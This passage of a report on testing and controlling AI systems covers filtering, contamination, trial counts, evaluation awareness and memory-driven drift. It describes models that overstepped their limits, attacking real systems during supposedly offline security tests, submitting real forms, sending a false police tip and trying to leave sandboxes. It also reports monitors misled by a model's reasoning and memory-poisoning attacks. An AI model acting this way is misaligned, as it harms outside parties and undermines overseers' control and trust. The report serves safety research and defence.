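The last column of the table shows the effect of fine-tuning on about 3,100 attractive pictures that four classifiers had all judged safe. The rate for the cleanest model in that column rose by 8.7 points, which put it above the pre-fine-tuning rate of the model trained on 1.2 percent unsafe images. Filtering still helped, but the gap between the cleanest and dirtiest models narrowed from 9.8 points to 6.9. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning made images more realistic, which made unsafe content easier to recognise. If so, the model became better at using the knowledge it had, rather than regaining what was missing.

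Results differed for other kinds of model. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the biothreat knowledge of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, though it quickly undid circuit breaking. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest protein model on measurements of non-viral mutations, and its rank correlation on viral ones rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63 percent of its original gap to the unfiltered twin. But the same fine-tuning also improved the twin, so the gap between the two shrank only from 0.116 to 0.091. The comparison with an equally fine-tuned twin better shows a developer whether the filter still has an effect, but the absolute improvement matters more to an outsider who wants to use the model.

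Any test of an open-weight model should include this check, because people often fine-tune models for innocent reasons. A company that adapts a filtered image generator to its house style could weaken the safeguard without knowing it existed.

### Open-weight and developer-served models

How much each of these weaknesses matters depends on who runs the model.

| Way to restore the capability | Open-weight model | Developer-served model |
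|---|---|---|
| Putting documents in the context | Developer can't prevent it | Developer can screen inputs and outputs |
| Search tools | Users connect whatever they like | Developer can restrict tools and sources |
| Harmless fine-tuning | Anyone can do it without further tests | Developer can test the result before use |
| Retraining on the removed subject | Limited by data, skill and computing | Developer can refuse, unless someone steals the weights |

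For a served model, filtering is one layer of protection among several. The developer still needs to monitor what the model reads and writes, but monitors miss some attacks, and a filtered model has less to reveal when they do. The model's ability to use documents in context can also be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues propose connecting a filtered model to a database of sensitive knowledge only when it is working for trusted users. A vetted vaccine laboratory, for example, would get the knowledge, and the developer could withdraw access without retraining the model.

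A developer who releases the weights has none of these later controls, so the retraining test matters most for open-weight models. The developer should run it before release, with a budget at least as large as a plausible attacker's and the best data such an attacker could obtain. If recovering the removed knowledge costs $80 and the data are public, filtering alone does not justify releasing a model whose unfiltered version would be too dangerous to release.

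Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the model or to the data needed to retrain it. Their results give some support to data controls, because filtering mainly affected the virus families it removed, and the models did not readily make up for the loss by learning from other families. But the controls would also have to cover close relatives of the removed viruses. When Wei and colleagues retrained Evo 2 on some species of a viral genus, it learned to predict an excluded species of the same genus in less than an hour on one chip. When they instead excluded a whole genus and retrained the model on the rest of its family, forty times as many steps produced no significant improvement in one case and only partial improvement in the other.

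## Testing a version before release

A developer that is satisfied a version lacks the knowledge it should lack still has to find out how that version will behave in ordinary use. Drexler argued that keeping a product apart from the process that develops it makes tests informative. For the hospital summariser, this holds only if four conditions are met. The model must not have seen the test notes, or good summaries of them, during training. The notes must resemble those of the patients it will serve. The company must test the version it is going to sell, with the same instructions, tools and safeguards. The system must behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. If any of these conditions fails, the test still produces a normal-looking score.

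### Contamination

Data contamination raises a score without raising ability. If a share c of the test questions has leaked into the training data, and the model answers leaked questions correctly with probability m and the others with probability a, its expected score is

score = (1 − c)a + cm.

Suppose a model would solve 60 percent of a set of test problems if it had seen none of them in training. If a fifth of them have leaked into its training data and it gets 95 percent of those right, it will score 67 percent. A developer comparing this with an older version's 60 percent would probably conclude that the new version was better.

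In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability, and advised other developers to stop too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision. Each problem is a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the repair, and has to write a change that passes tests it can't see. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. But the projects are public, and many developers train their models on them.

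To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the task for some problems. Gemini did this for one problem when given only the problem's identification number. GPT-5 had the answers and could have given them away, so another model checked the worst cases for this. The method can't show how much contamination raised the scores, and a model that fails to recite a repair may still have benefited from seeing it.

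Many of the problems were also faulty. OpenAI audited 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, did not consistently solve, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 of them (59.4 percent). A model that solved every problem in the set except those 82 would score 83.6 percent. The best score had already reached 80.9 percent, which left little room for genuine improvement.

The faults and the leaks made each other worse, because a model could pass a faulty test by remembering details missing from the problem description. In one problem from the web framework Django, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that wasn't in the description. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes. The model solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and a better programmer with no memory of the projects might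 have failed them.

A held-out set measures contamination more directly. The developer writes new problems of the same kind, keeps them private and compares the model's scores on the public and private problems. If the model gets 67 percent on the public problems and 60 percent on the private ones, it has probably memorised some answers. This inference assumes that the two sets are equally difficult, which is hard to guarantee.

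Test writers can also put a canary string, a long random marker that appears nowhere else, in every file of a test. Developers can then easily search their training data for the marker and remove whatever contains it. If a trained model can complete the marker from its first few characters, some of the files were in its training data. However, people who copy a question into a blog post usually leave out the marker, so the search misses those copies.

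OpenAI recommends using canary strings strictly, protecting published tests with passwords and, above all, having experts write tests privately, although these cost much more. In the meantime, it suggests using SWE-bench Pro, a newer public set. The same questioning revealed some contamination in that set too, but it was rarer and milder, and no model could recite a complete repair.

### How many trials a test needs

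A company might run its summariser on 10,000 notes and find no dangerous omissions. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3/n,

which statisticians call the rule of three. After 10,000 clean trials, the company can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.03 percent. At a million uses a day, that would still allow up to 300 failures a day. To bring the limit down to one a day, the company would need three million clean trials.

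The true rate may be far lower than the limit, and 300 clumsy sentences a day would hardly matter. But for omissions that could kill a patient, a test of this size that finds no errors is weaker evidence than it seems.

It becomes weaker still if the trials are not independent. Suppose the 10,000 notes come from ten hospitals, 1,000 from each, and results within a hospital have a correlation ρ of just 0.01. The usual correction divides the number of trials by

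1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number from each hospital. This leaves the equivalent of about 910 independent trials, and the limit rises to 0.33 percent, or 3,300 failures a day. The correction is only approximate for rare failures, but it shows why a thousand more notes from a new hospital are worth more than a thousand more from an old one.

Small tests are also poor at comparing versions. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic described choosing between two versions of its Mythos 5 model. One had trained on exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible. The other had trained without those exercises and with a penalty for asking unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but Anthropic chose it because the difference was within the normal variation between training runs and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic now thinks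 that removing the exercises was a mistake that probably helped to make Mythos 5 unusually misaligned.

### When use differs from the test

More trials don't help if they are the wrong kind of trials. In 2010 the computer scientist Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved a limit on how much distribution shift can raise a classifier's error:

ε_use(h) ≤ ε_test(h) + ½ d(test, use) + λ.

The result applies to yes-or-no decisions, so let h be a checker that decides whether a draft summary leaves out an allergy. The first term on the right, ε_test(h), is the checker's error rate on inputs like those in the test, and ε_use(h) is its error rate on the inputs it receives in use.

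The term d measures how much the two sets of inputs differ in ways this type of model can detect. Any two functions that the model could represent disagree on some fraction of test inputs and some fraction of inputs in use. The largest gap between those two fractions, over all pairs of functions, is ½ d. If no pair has a gap, the shift can't matter to a model of this type.

The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of test error and error in use that any single function of this type could achieve. It is large when the right answer depends on the setting. For example, one hospital may write "MS" for multiple sclerosis and another for morphine sulphate, so a checker that sees only the notes can't be right about both.

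If the test error is 2 percent, ½ d is 0.10 and λ is 0.01, the error in use can be at most 13 percent. For a large neural network, the formula almost never gives a useful limit. The network can represent so many functions that some pair of them will agree on nearly all the test inputs and disagree on nearly all the inputs in use. Then ½ d is close to 1, and the formula only limits the error rate to about 100 percent. Calculating λ also requires correct answers for inputs in use, which a developer seldom has before release. Finally, the formula covers only yes-or-no decisions, so it doesn't apply to a system that writes summaries.

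The bound is more useful as advice about what to measure. A company can train a small classifier to distinguish its test notes from a sample of notes from the hospitals that will use the product. If the classifier does no better than guessing, the test notes are probably representative, at least in ways the classifier can detect. If it succeeds, the company can check which features it relies on, such as longer stays or unfamiliar abbreviations, and add notes with those features to the test set.

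Differences in the system, such as a new context limit, matter as well as differences in the notes. Developers sometimes deliberately test a system that differs from the one they release. Anthropic reports that it normally runs its security tests on models without the filters included in released versions, because the filters would block the tests. The results show what the model is willing and able to do on its own. That is what matters if somebody steals the weights, but it can overstate the danger from the released product.

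### Models that recognise tests

The features that let a classifier tell test inputs from real ones are also available to the model under test. Researchers call a model's ability to use them "evaluation awareness."

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of each of six models to separate test prompts from deployment prompts. Every classifier scored above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5. These scores are well short of certainty, and they don't prove that a model acts on the distinction. The classifiers may also be detecting differences in subject or style, which any good language model would represent whether or not it recognized a test.

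Larger models seem better at recognizing when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that this ability increased with size along a regular curve in the Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Phi-3 families. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites a study in which Claude Sonnet 3.7, when shown transcripts of alignment tests, often worked out exactly what the tests were for. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all reported evaluation awareness in their own models, but *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* points out that they used different measures, so their figures can't be compared.

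A model spoils a test if it recognises the test and behaves differently as a result. In a 2025 study of harmful behaviour such as leaking secrets to competitors, Anthropic told Claude to assess whether it was in a test or a real deployment before it acted. Claude misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test.

A year later, Anthropic found the opposite when it put several models through a simulated security exercise 150 times each. Claude Opus 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 31 percent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent, but only after their output had described the setting as simulated.

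The two patterns distort test results in opposite directions. In the invented figures below, a model classifies 80 percent of tests and 5 percent of real situations as tests.

| Pattern | Failure rate when it thinks it is in a test | Failure rate otherwise | Measured in testing | In use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves better in tests | 1% | 10% | 2.8% | 9.6% |
| Behaves worse in tests | 10% | 1% | 8.2% | 1.5% |

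With the first pattern, the developer releases a model that fails more than three times as often as its tests suggested. With the second pattern, the test exaggerates the problem, but a third of the model's failures in use come from the few real situations that it mistakes for tests, and testing would reveal little about how often it makes that mistake.

Developers can read a model's written reasoning and set aside the runs in which it mentions being tested. This helps, but models don't always write down everything that influences them. Developers can also make tests more realistic. Anthropic found this difficult because another model writes the messages from the simulated people, and these can sound machine-written. When a model writes that such a setting is fake, it is correct, so it is hard to know how worrying its behavior there is.

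Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant behaviour in it that no practical amount of testing will find.

### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, Anthropic's models mistook the real world for a test. Anthropic disclosed in July that three of them had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests that were supposed to be offline. It later found a fourth case, from January. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, and that OpenAI had also disclosed a case of models reaching real systems.

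Each test was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access. Mythos 5 found that it did have access but kept describing its surroundings as a simulation. It published a malicious package in the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and fifteen systems installed the package.

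Anthropic at first said the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, but withdrew this explanation after further experiments. Its researchers changed the evidence at points in the transcripts and reran the models from there. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but generally carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

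Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. Further evidence that the company was real had no effect. The model engaged with the target in about 69 percent of reruns, but this fell to 23 percent when a notice on the company's system said that access was not permitted, and to zero when there was an explicit note from the operator. Anthropic could therefore have learned something about Mythos 5 from a more realistic test, but for Opus 4.7 it was more important to vary what the model was told about permission.

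The audits before release had given no warning of misconduct this serious. Anthropic had never tried a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within its permitted scope. The behaviour was also rare. The July search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found six runs of this kind, four of them attempts at the same exercise. A random sample of 10,000 transcripts would have had roughly a 65 percent chance of containing none of them.

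Anthropic has since added such situations to its standard tests. The table gives results for a set of simulated exercises that the model can solve only by going outside the permitted scope, and for a set of ordinary technical tasks that it can't finish without testing or breaking the limits of its sandbox.

| Model | Severely harmful act in the security exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
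| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The newer models are clearly better than Mythos 5, but the models rank quite differently in the two columns. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox, yet it committed a severely harmful act in a third of the security exercises. Sonnet 4.6 was the most likely to try to leave but was fairly restrained in the security exercises. A developer who had run only one of these tests would have learned little about how the models would do on the other. Anthropic warns that the rates are probably inflated, because the program running each simulation tries to provoke bad behaviour.

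Separating training from the real world may have contributed to the problem. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and the company suggests that this may bias a model towards concluding that it is in one whenever it is unsure. In about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying that the website or application was simulated. It was right each time, and the acts harmed nobody. The explanation is only plausible, because Anthropic found no single cause for the incidents and these justifications became rarer as training went on. If it is correct, developers who train models in sealed environments also have to teach them to act as though the consequences were real.

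### Mistakes on live websites

The security exercises were unusual because they told a model to attack something. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described unintended actions by models on real websites, some belonging to US federal, state and local government agencies. The actions fell into four groups: using a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, working around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and evading the limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged the effects to be minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the break-ins.

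Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several cases. An unreleased research model was given a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it, and the model then filled in and submitted the real form. Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the last step of another form, but submitted it several times because it expected a further confirmation page.

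On July 18, the same model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample content and did not mean to deceive anyone. The police system marked the tip as spam, so no detective followed it up. Anthropic did not discover the tip until September 28, and the police department called the delay "unacceptable".

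Most of these failures could have happened even if the model hadn't believed it was in a simulation, because the developers were testing systems where an ordinary mistake could affect people outside the company. According to Anthropic, the earlier security tests ran on separate equipment with no access to its own sensitive systems or customer data. That separation held, but the safeguards meant to protect everyone else failed.

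### Isolated tests and realistic tests

Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the suspension will last until the company establishes that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. The company has moved some public tests offline and dropped others.

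Like every way of testing an agent that uses the web, this has a drawback. It protects outsiders, but Anthropic will know less about how its models behave on the real internet.

| Test environment | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Invented websites, fully sealed off | Mistakes affect nobody | The model may recognise the setting, and real sites fail in ways nobody thought to invent |
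| Saved copies of real websites | Pages are realistic and every version meets the same ones | Copies go out of date, and forms or searches may not work |
| Live internet, reading only | Inputs are current and real | Shows little about how the model acts, and the model may get round the limits |
| Live internet with a monitor that blocks bad actions | Closest to use | Outsiders bear the cost when the monitor misses something |

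Monitors have improved. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The Tribune adds that the newer detection tools blocked every case in the October report. This check is necessary but weak, because those cases prompted the changes. The tools' performance on mistakes that nobody has seen yet would be much more informative.

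A monitor can also make the same error as the model it watches. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. It flagged about 50 percent once the researchers hid the reasoning. By contrast, the filters that ship with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents disclosed in July.

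Developers should probably choose the test environment according to the harm a mistake could do. Tests that involve attacking something should run in a fully sealed environment, and the developer should check the seal by trying to get out, since writing "no internet access" in the instructions does not block access. Tests of ordinary browsing can start on saved copies of websites and move to the live web later, with a monitor that can block the model's actions and a list of sites whose owners have agreed to take part. If a model passes the sealed tests but behaves differently on the live web, the developer also learns how far to trust the sealed tests.

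Bounded services largely avoid this dilemma. The hospital summariser reads notes and returns a draft, so a sealed copy of the records reproduces nearly everything the summariser will handle in use. An agent told to get patients home sooner might write to pharmacies, fill in insurers' forms and telephone relatives. To test it properly, the company would have to imitate all those people convincingly or let an unapproved system contact them.

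## Controlling what a released system goes on learning

A test before release describes the system as it was on the day of the test. Drexler's claim that a released version can be a fixed object holds for the hospital summariser's weights. But its context on day t has four parts, three of which can change without anyone approving a new version:

cₜ = (standing instructions, sₜ, mₜ, eₜ),

where sₜ is what the user supplies in the current session, mₜ is what the system has saved from earlier sessions, and eₜ is what it gets from outside documents and tools.

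### Four layers that can change

| Layer | What developers can fix | What they can erase | What they can log | What users lose if it never changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | All of them, until the next version | Little, except by going back to an older version | The exact version | Improvement from experience |
| Context within a session | Standing instructions and the length limit | All of it, when the session ends | The full text | Any ability to handle their own case |
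| Memory between sessions | A snapshot, and who or what may add to it | Single entries, though not always what came from them | Every entry saved and retrieved | Continuity, so they repeat themselves |
| Outside documents and tools | Saved copies and tool versions | Access, but not the original | What the system read and called | Current information |

Memory is the hardest of these to clean. If an agent notes that a doctor likes short summaries and later uses that note to write a general procedure for summaries, deleting the note leaves the procedure in place. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that bad content can persist, spread and be hard to remove, and that developers lack good ways to check whether a deletion has worked. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends treating memory as its own security boundary, with separate controls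 on writing, retention, retrieval and deletion.

Freezing everything is also dangerous. If the summariser checks prescriptions against a saved copy of a drug database, its behaviour is easier to reproduce, but it will miss any warning that the database's owner has added since the copy was made.

### Identical requests with different answers

Even when all four layers stay the same, the random choice of tokens can vary the output. Developers can turn off this random choice by setting the "temperature" to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable token, but the output can still vary.

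For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines sent an open-weight model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City".

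The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is and affects the order in which the chips add numbers. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and therefore the rest of a patient's summary.

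Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the first version of this fix and 42 with an improved one. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) puts the slowdown at about 34 percent. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or type of chips can also alter a model's answers and even its accuracy, especially in models that reason at length before answering.

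This makes a bad summary harder to investigate, because rerunning the same version on the same notes may not reproduce it. It is much less of a problem for testing, because the variation doesn't build up over time and a developer can measure it by running each test several times.

### What happened to Tay

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the standard example of a system that learned the wrong things in use. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 as an experiment in "conversational understanding", according to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019). Within a day it was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline. In its first statement, Microsoft attributed the messages to Tay's learning: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate" (quoted in Ingram, 2016).

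It is less clear how far learning caused Tay's offensive posts. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2016) reports that users could make Tay post almost anything by writing "repeat after me", which requires no learning. Microsoft's Peter Lee admitted to "a critical oversight for this specific attack". flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* argues that the feature was a leftover rule from an open-source chatbot library, so the real failure was poor quality control. But the feature can't explain everything, because *Tay AI Chatbot* points out that Tay also produced offensive replies without the phrase, such as an answer that the Holocaust was "made up". It adds that it is unclear whether Tay's developers built in the repeating or Tay learned it.

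Tay is therefore good evidence that the public will quickly find inputs the developers didn't test, but weak evidence about learning in use. There are now much better experiments on that.

### Agents that change themselves

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied self-evolving agents, which alter parts of themselves as they work. After each task, such an agent updates itself by a rule

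θ′ = f(θ, τ, r),

where θ stands for its changeable parts, τ for the record of what it did, and r for the feedback it received. Developers usually design f to improve performance on tasks, and nothing in the rule has to preserve safety. Shao and colleagues tested changes to the weights, memory, tools and workflow separately. The table gives their results for memory and workflow on harmful coding requests.

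| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After an attempted fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Did the harmful task | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Did the harmful task | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

In the memory experiment, an agent worked through ordinary programming problems for three rounds and saved the strategies that helped, without any change to its weights. The fix was to instruct the agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently. In the workflow experiment, an optimiser produced a harmless-looking design that made three attempts at a task and chose the best. The choosing step tended to pick the most detailed attempt, which for a harmful request could be the most harmful one. Instructing that step to consider safety helped only slightly.

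Models that trained on tasks they had generated themselves also became less safe, even when the tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful. Extra safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its original rate. An agent trained to operate a computer lost its tendency to avoid phishing sites.

Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks in which they could write a tool for the first task and reuse it on a riskier second one. Across eight models, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5 percent of cases on average. This shows that agents write insecure tools, but not that they become less safe over time. Agents were also poor at rejecting public code with hidden malicious parts. The best of six models refused 7.3 percent of the samples, and 69 percent when instructed to check for danger.

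A decline can also be sudden. Shao and colleagues ran a customer service agent for 100 rounds and gave it the same ten test questions every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until it collapsed at round 60. In the preceding rounds, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and started to associate refunds with high ratings. This was a single run with few questions, but it is a good reason not to assume that an agent will stay safe because it has been safe for several weeks.

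### Memories of harmless work

The coding agent's context was longer after it had saved its strategies, and long contexts can weaken a model's safeguards whatever they contain. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the memories' content from the effect of length. They gave seven models memories that came only from harmless tasks, without changing their weights, and then made harmful requests. In one set of web tasks, GPT-4o carried out 37 percent of these requests without memories, 51 percent with them, and 38 percent when extra instructions of the same length replaced the memories. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 17, 22 and 17 percent.

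The content of the memories therefore caused the increase in unsafe behavior. Zhao and colleagues explain that memories of completed tasks record how to get something done but seldom when to refuse. But some of the increase came from greater competence. In 18 to 39 percent of the cases that became unsafe in a household simulation, the memories had mainly corrected the format of the agent's output, which let it finish a harmful task it would previously have failed. Adding memories of refusals made the agents safer, but they also began to refuse harmless requests.

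Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, came closest to comparing an agent on its first day with the same agent weeks later. They put the same 40 questions to a snapshot of the agent's memory after every 200 interactions. They kept the questions fixed because counting failures over time would have been misleading. When they ran an email assistant on a mailbox from the energy company Enron, failures rose whether or not the assistant had a memory, because the emails became more sensitive as the company approached collapse. They counted a failure only if the agent was safe without its memory and they could trace the unsafe content to a saved entry.

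In a simulated medical practice and a simulated university office, the rate of failures caused by memory rose to between 30 and 50 percent for designs that searched widely through their history. It mostly stayed between 10 and 20 percent for a design that kept only recent exchanges. Shuffling the interactions didn't remove the upward trend, so the amount of stored material seems to matter more than its order. A typical failure in the medical practice would be answering one diabetic patient's question with details of another's treatment. A real office should expect much lower rates, because the test used questions that had already caused failures in a pilot. Randomly chosen questions showed the same upward trend at lower rates.

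Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABench*, compared personal assistants that could rewrite their instructions, memory or tools with otherwise identical assistants that could not. Learning raised the share of later tasks completed from 35.7 to 47.2 percent. The learning agents also failed 43.9 percent of the safety tests, while the fixed agents failed none, but this contrast is artificial because a search procedure had looked for tests that only the learning agents failed. Across all the tests tried during the search, the learning agents failed 32 percent and the fixed agents 24 percent. Even this gap is probably too large, because the search kept revising tasks to make only the learning agents fail. Changes to tools were the most dangerous. For example, one agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only when the caller asked it to.

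Conversational assistants have related problems. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models that had memories of their users. In cases designed to provoke failures, the median model inappropriately brought up unrelated memories 53 percent of the time and reinforced the user's existing biases 97 percent of the time.

All these tests are deliberately difficult, so they show that memory can make a system less safe but not how often it does. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, also reports that nobody has yet shown how common such drift is when no attacker is involved.

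### Checking what an agent saves and retrieves

Warnings in an agent's instructions are easy to add, but they recovered only part of the lost safety in Shao and colleagues' experiments. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also found them insufficient against misleading memories. Checking each memory entry when the agent saves it and again when the agent retrieves it seems to work better.

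In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this on skills, which are procedures that an agent saves for reuse. In their example, a user asks a coding agent to set up a script that sends private configuration files to an outside address, and to save it as the team's standard. Much later, someone asks for the standard scripts, and the agent sends out that person's files too. The researchers ran 21 combinations of agents and learning methods through sequences of 21 tasks, nine of them malicious, and kept only the saved skills between tasks. All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in a later session that contained only harmless requests.

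Mao and colleagues' safeguard has a second model read each new skill and delete or narrow the unsafe parts, without adding any text. When the agent later looks for a skill, the safeguard favours useful, low-risk ones, and it retires those that have repeatedly led to harm. On the one agent where they compared safeguards, this cut harm in the later session from 21.3 to 4.0 percent but also made the agent less useful. A variant put each repaired skill through what was in effect a small release test, trying it on harmless tasks before accepting it. This reduced harm by 16 points, almost as much, and kept usefulness within 1.3 points of the unprotected agent's.

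Developers can also monitor the agent as it works. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that examines retrieved memories before the agent answers. It caught 97 percent of failures in the medical practice and 98 percent in the university office, but its overall scores imply that about half of its alarms were false. That share would probably be higher in ordinary use, where failures are rarer. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught only 55 percent when the agent had changed its tools, because the reasoning can look harmless even when the tool causes harm.

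### Learning in deployed products

By late 2026, learning through memory was common in products, while learning by changing the model's weights still happened almost entirely in training runs. OpenClaw, an agent that works on its user's own computer, keeps its memory in text files that it reads and rewrites. Another agent, Hermes, reviews its work in the background and saves skills. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the main technical obstacle to learning through the weights is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new overwrites what the model already knew. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that 2026 would bring a satisfying solution.

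The coding company Cursor uses data from its users to update its models unusually often. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company collects users' reactions to its Composer model, calculates new weights from them, runs tests and releases the result if nothing has become significantly worse. It can repeat this process every five hours. In one comparison, users kept 2.28 percent more of the model's edits and sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies. For its autocomplete model, which handles over 400 million requests a day, Cursor needed only one and a half to two hours to release a version and collect data for the next training step. Both models have fixed weights between releases, so no copy learns as it works.

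The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a laboratory experiment in which a 27-billion-parameter open model edited its own weights without any training program and raised its score on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent. Three smaller models either made no edit or damaged themselves. Each session began from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate. The researchers call the separation between training and use "a limit of our tools", but they still want a person to approve every model made this way.

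### Whether training and deployment can stay apart

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that the separation between training and deployment will have to end. He compares current models to a brilliant student who has never been allowed to take an internship. Many employees become useful only after months in a job, and much of what they learn can't be found anywhere else. Developers can simulate a programming task thousands of times, but not an election campaign or the first year of a business. Patel thinks what models learn on the job must eventually go into their weights, because a context can't keep growing forever.

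Fixed models go out of date. Snowflake's *Continuous Training in Machine Learning* cites a study in which 91 percent of 128 combinations of model and dataset got worse over time. At the manufacturer Bosch, models that predict when machines need maintenance had to work across 25 product configurations over five years. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) reports that continual learning reduced cost-related measures there by more than 40 percent compared with other methods, including ordinary fine-tuning and separate models for each configuration. The Bosch result is a strong case for updating, but it compares ways of updating, so it doesn't show that a model has to learn between releases.

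The main reply to Patel is that developers can collect experience centrally, train a new version on it, test that version and then release it. Cursor shows that the whole cycle can take just hours. Patel also mentions another reply, that six months of experience might fit into a long enough context. That might make changing the weights unnecessary, but it would make control harder, because the learning would happen in memory, where each user's copy changes separately.

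Central updating has weaknesses too. Cursor's developers discarded training examples in which Composer used a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. By monitoring the released model, the company found that it had also learned to ask unnecessary questions instead of making risky edits. Tests that have to finish within a few hours can miss gradual changes like this. Central updating is also less suited to learning the habits of a single hospital, whose notes may not be allowed to leave the building.

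*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* cites a theoretical result that, under certain assumptions, a system can't combine continuous self-evolution, complete isolation and unchanged safety. If this is right, a system that keeps learning needs some outside check. Separating training from deployment can provide that check for changes to the weights, though it slows learning somewhat. For memory, developers could check entries more strictly the more they can affect what the agent does. A note that a patient prefers to be called Meg needs little scrutiny, but a procedure that the agent will run on every future patient needs something close to a release test.

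### From day one to day thirty

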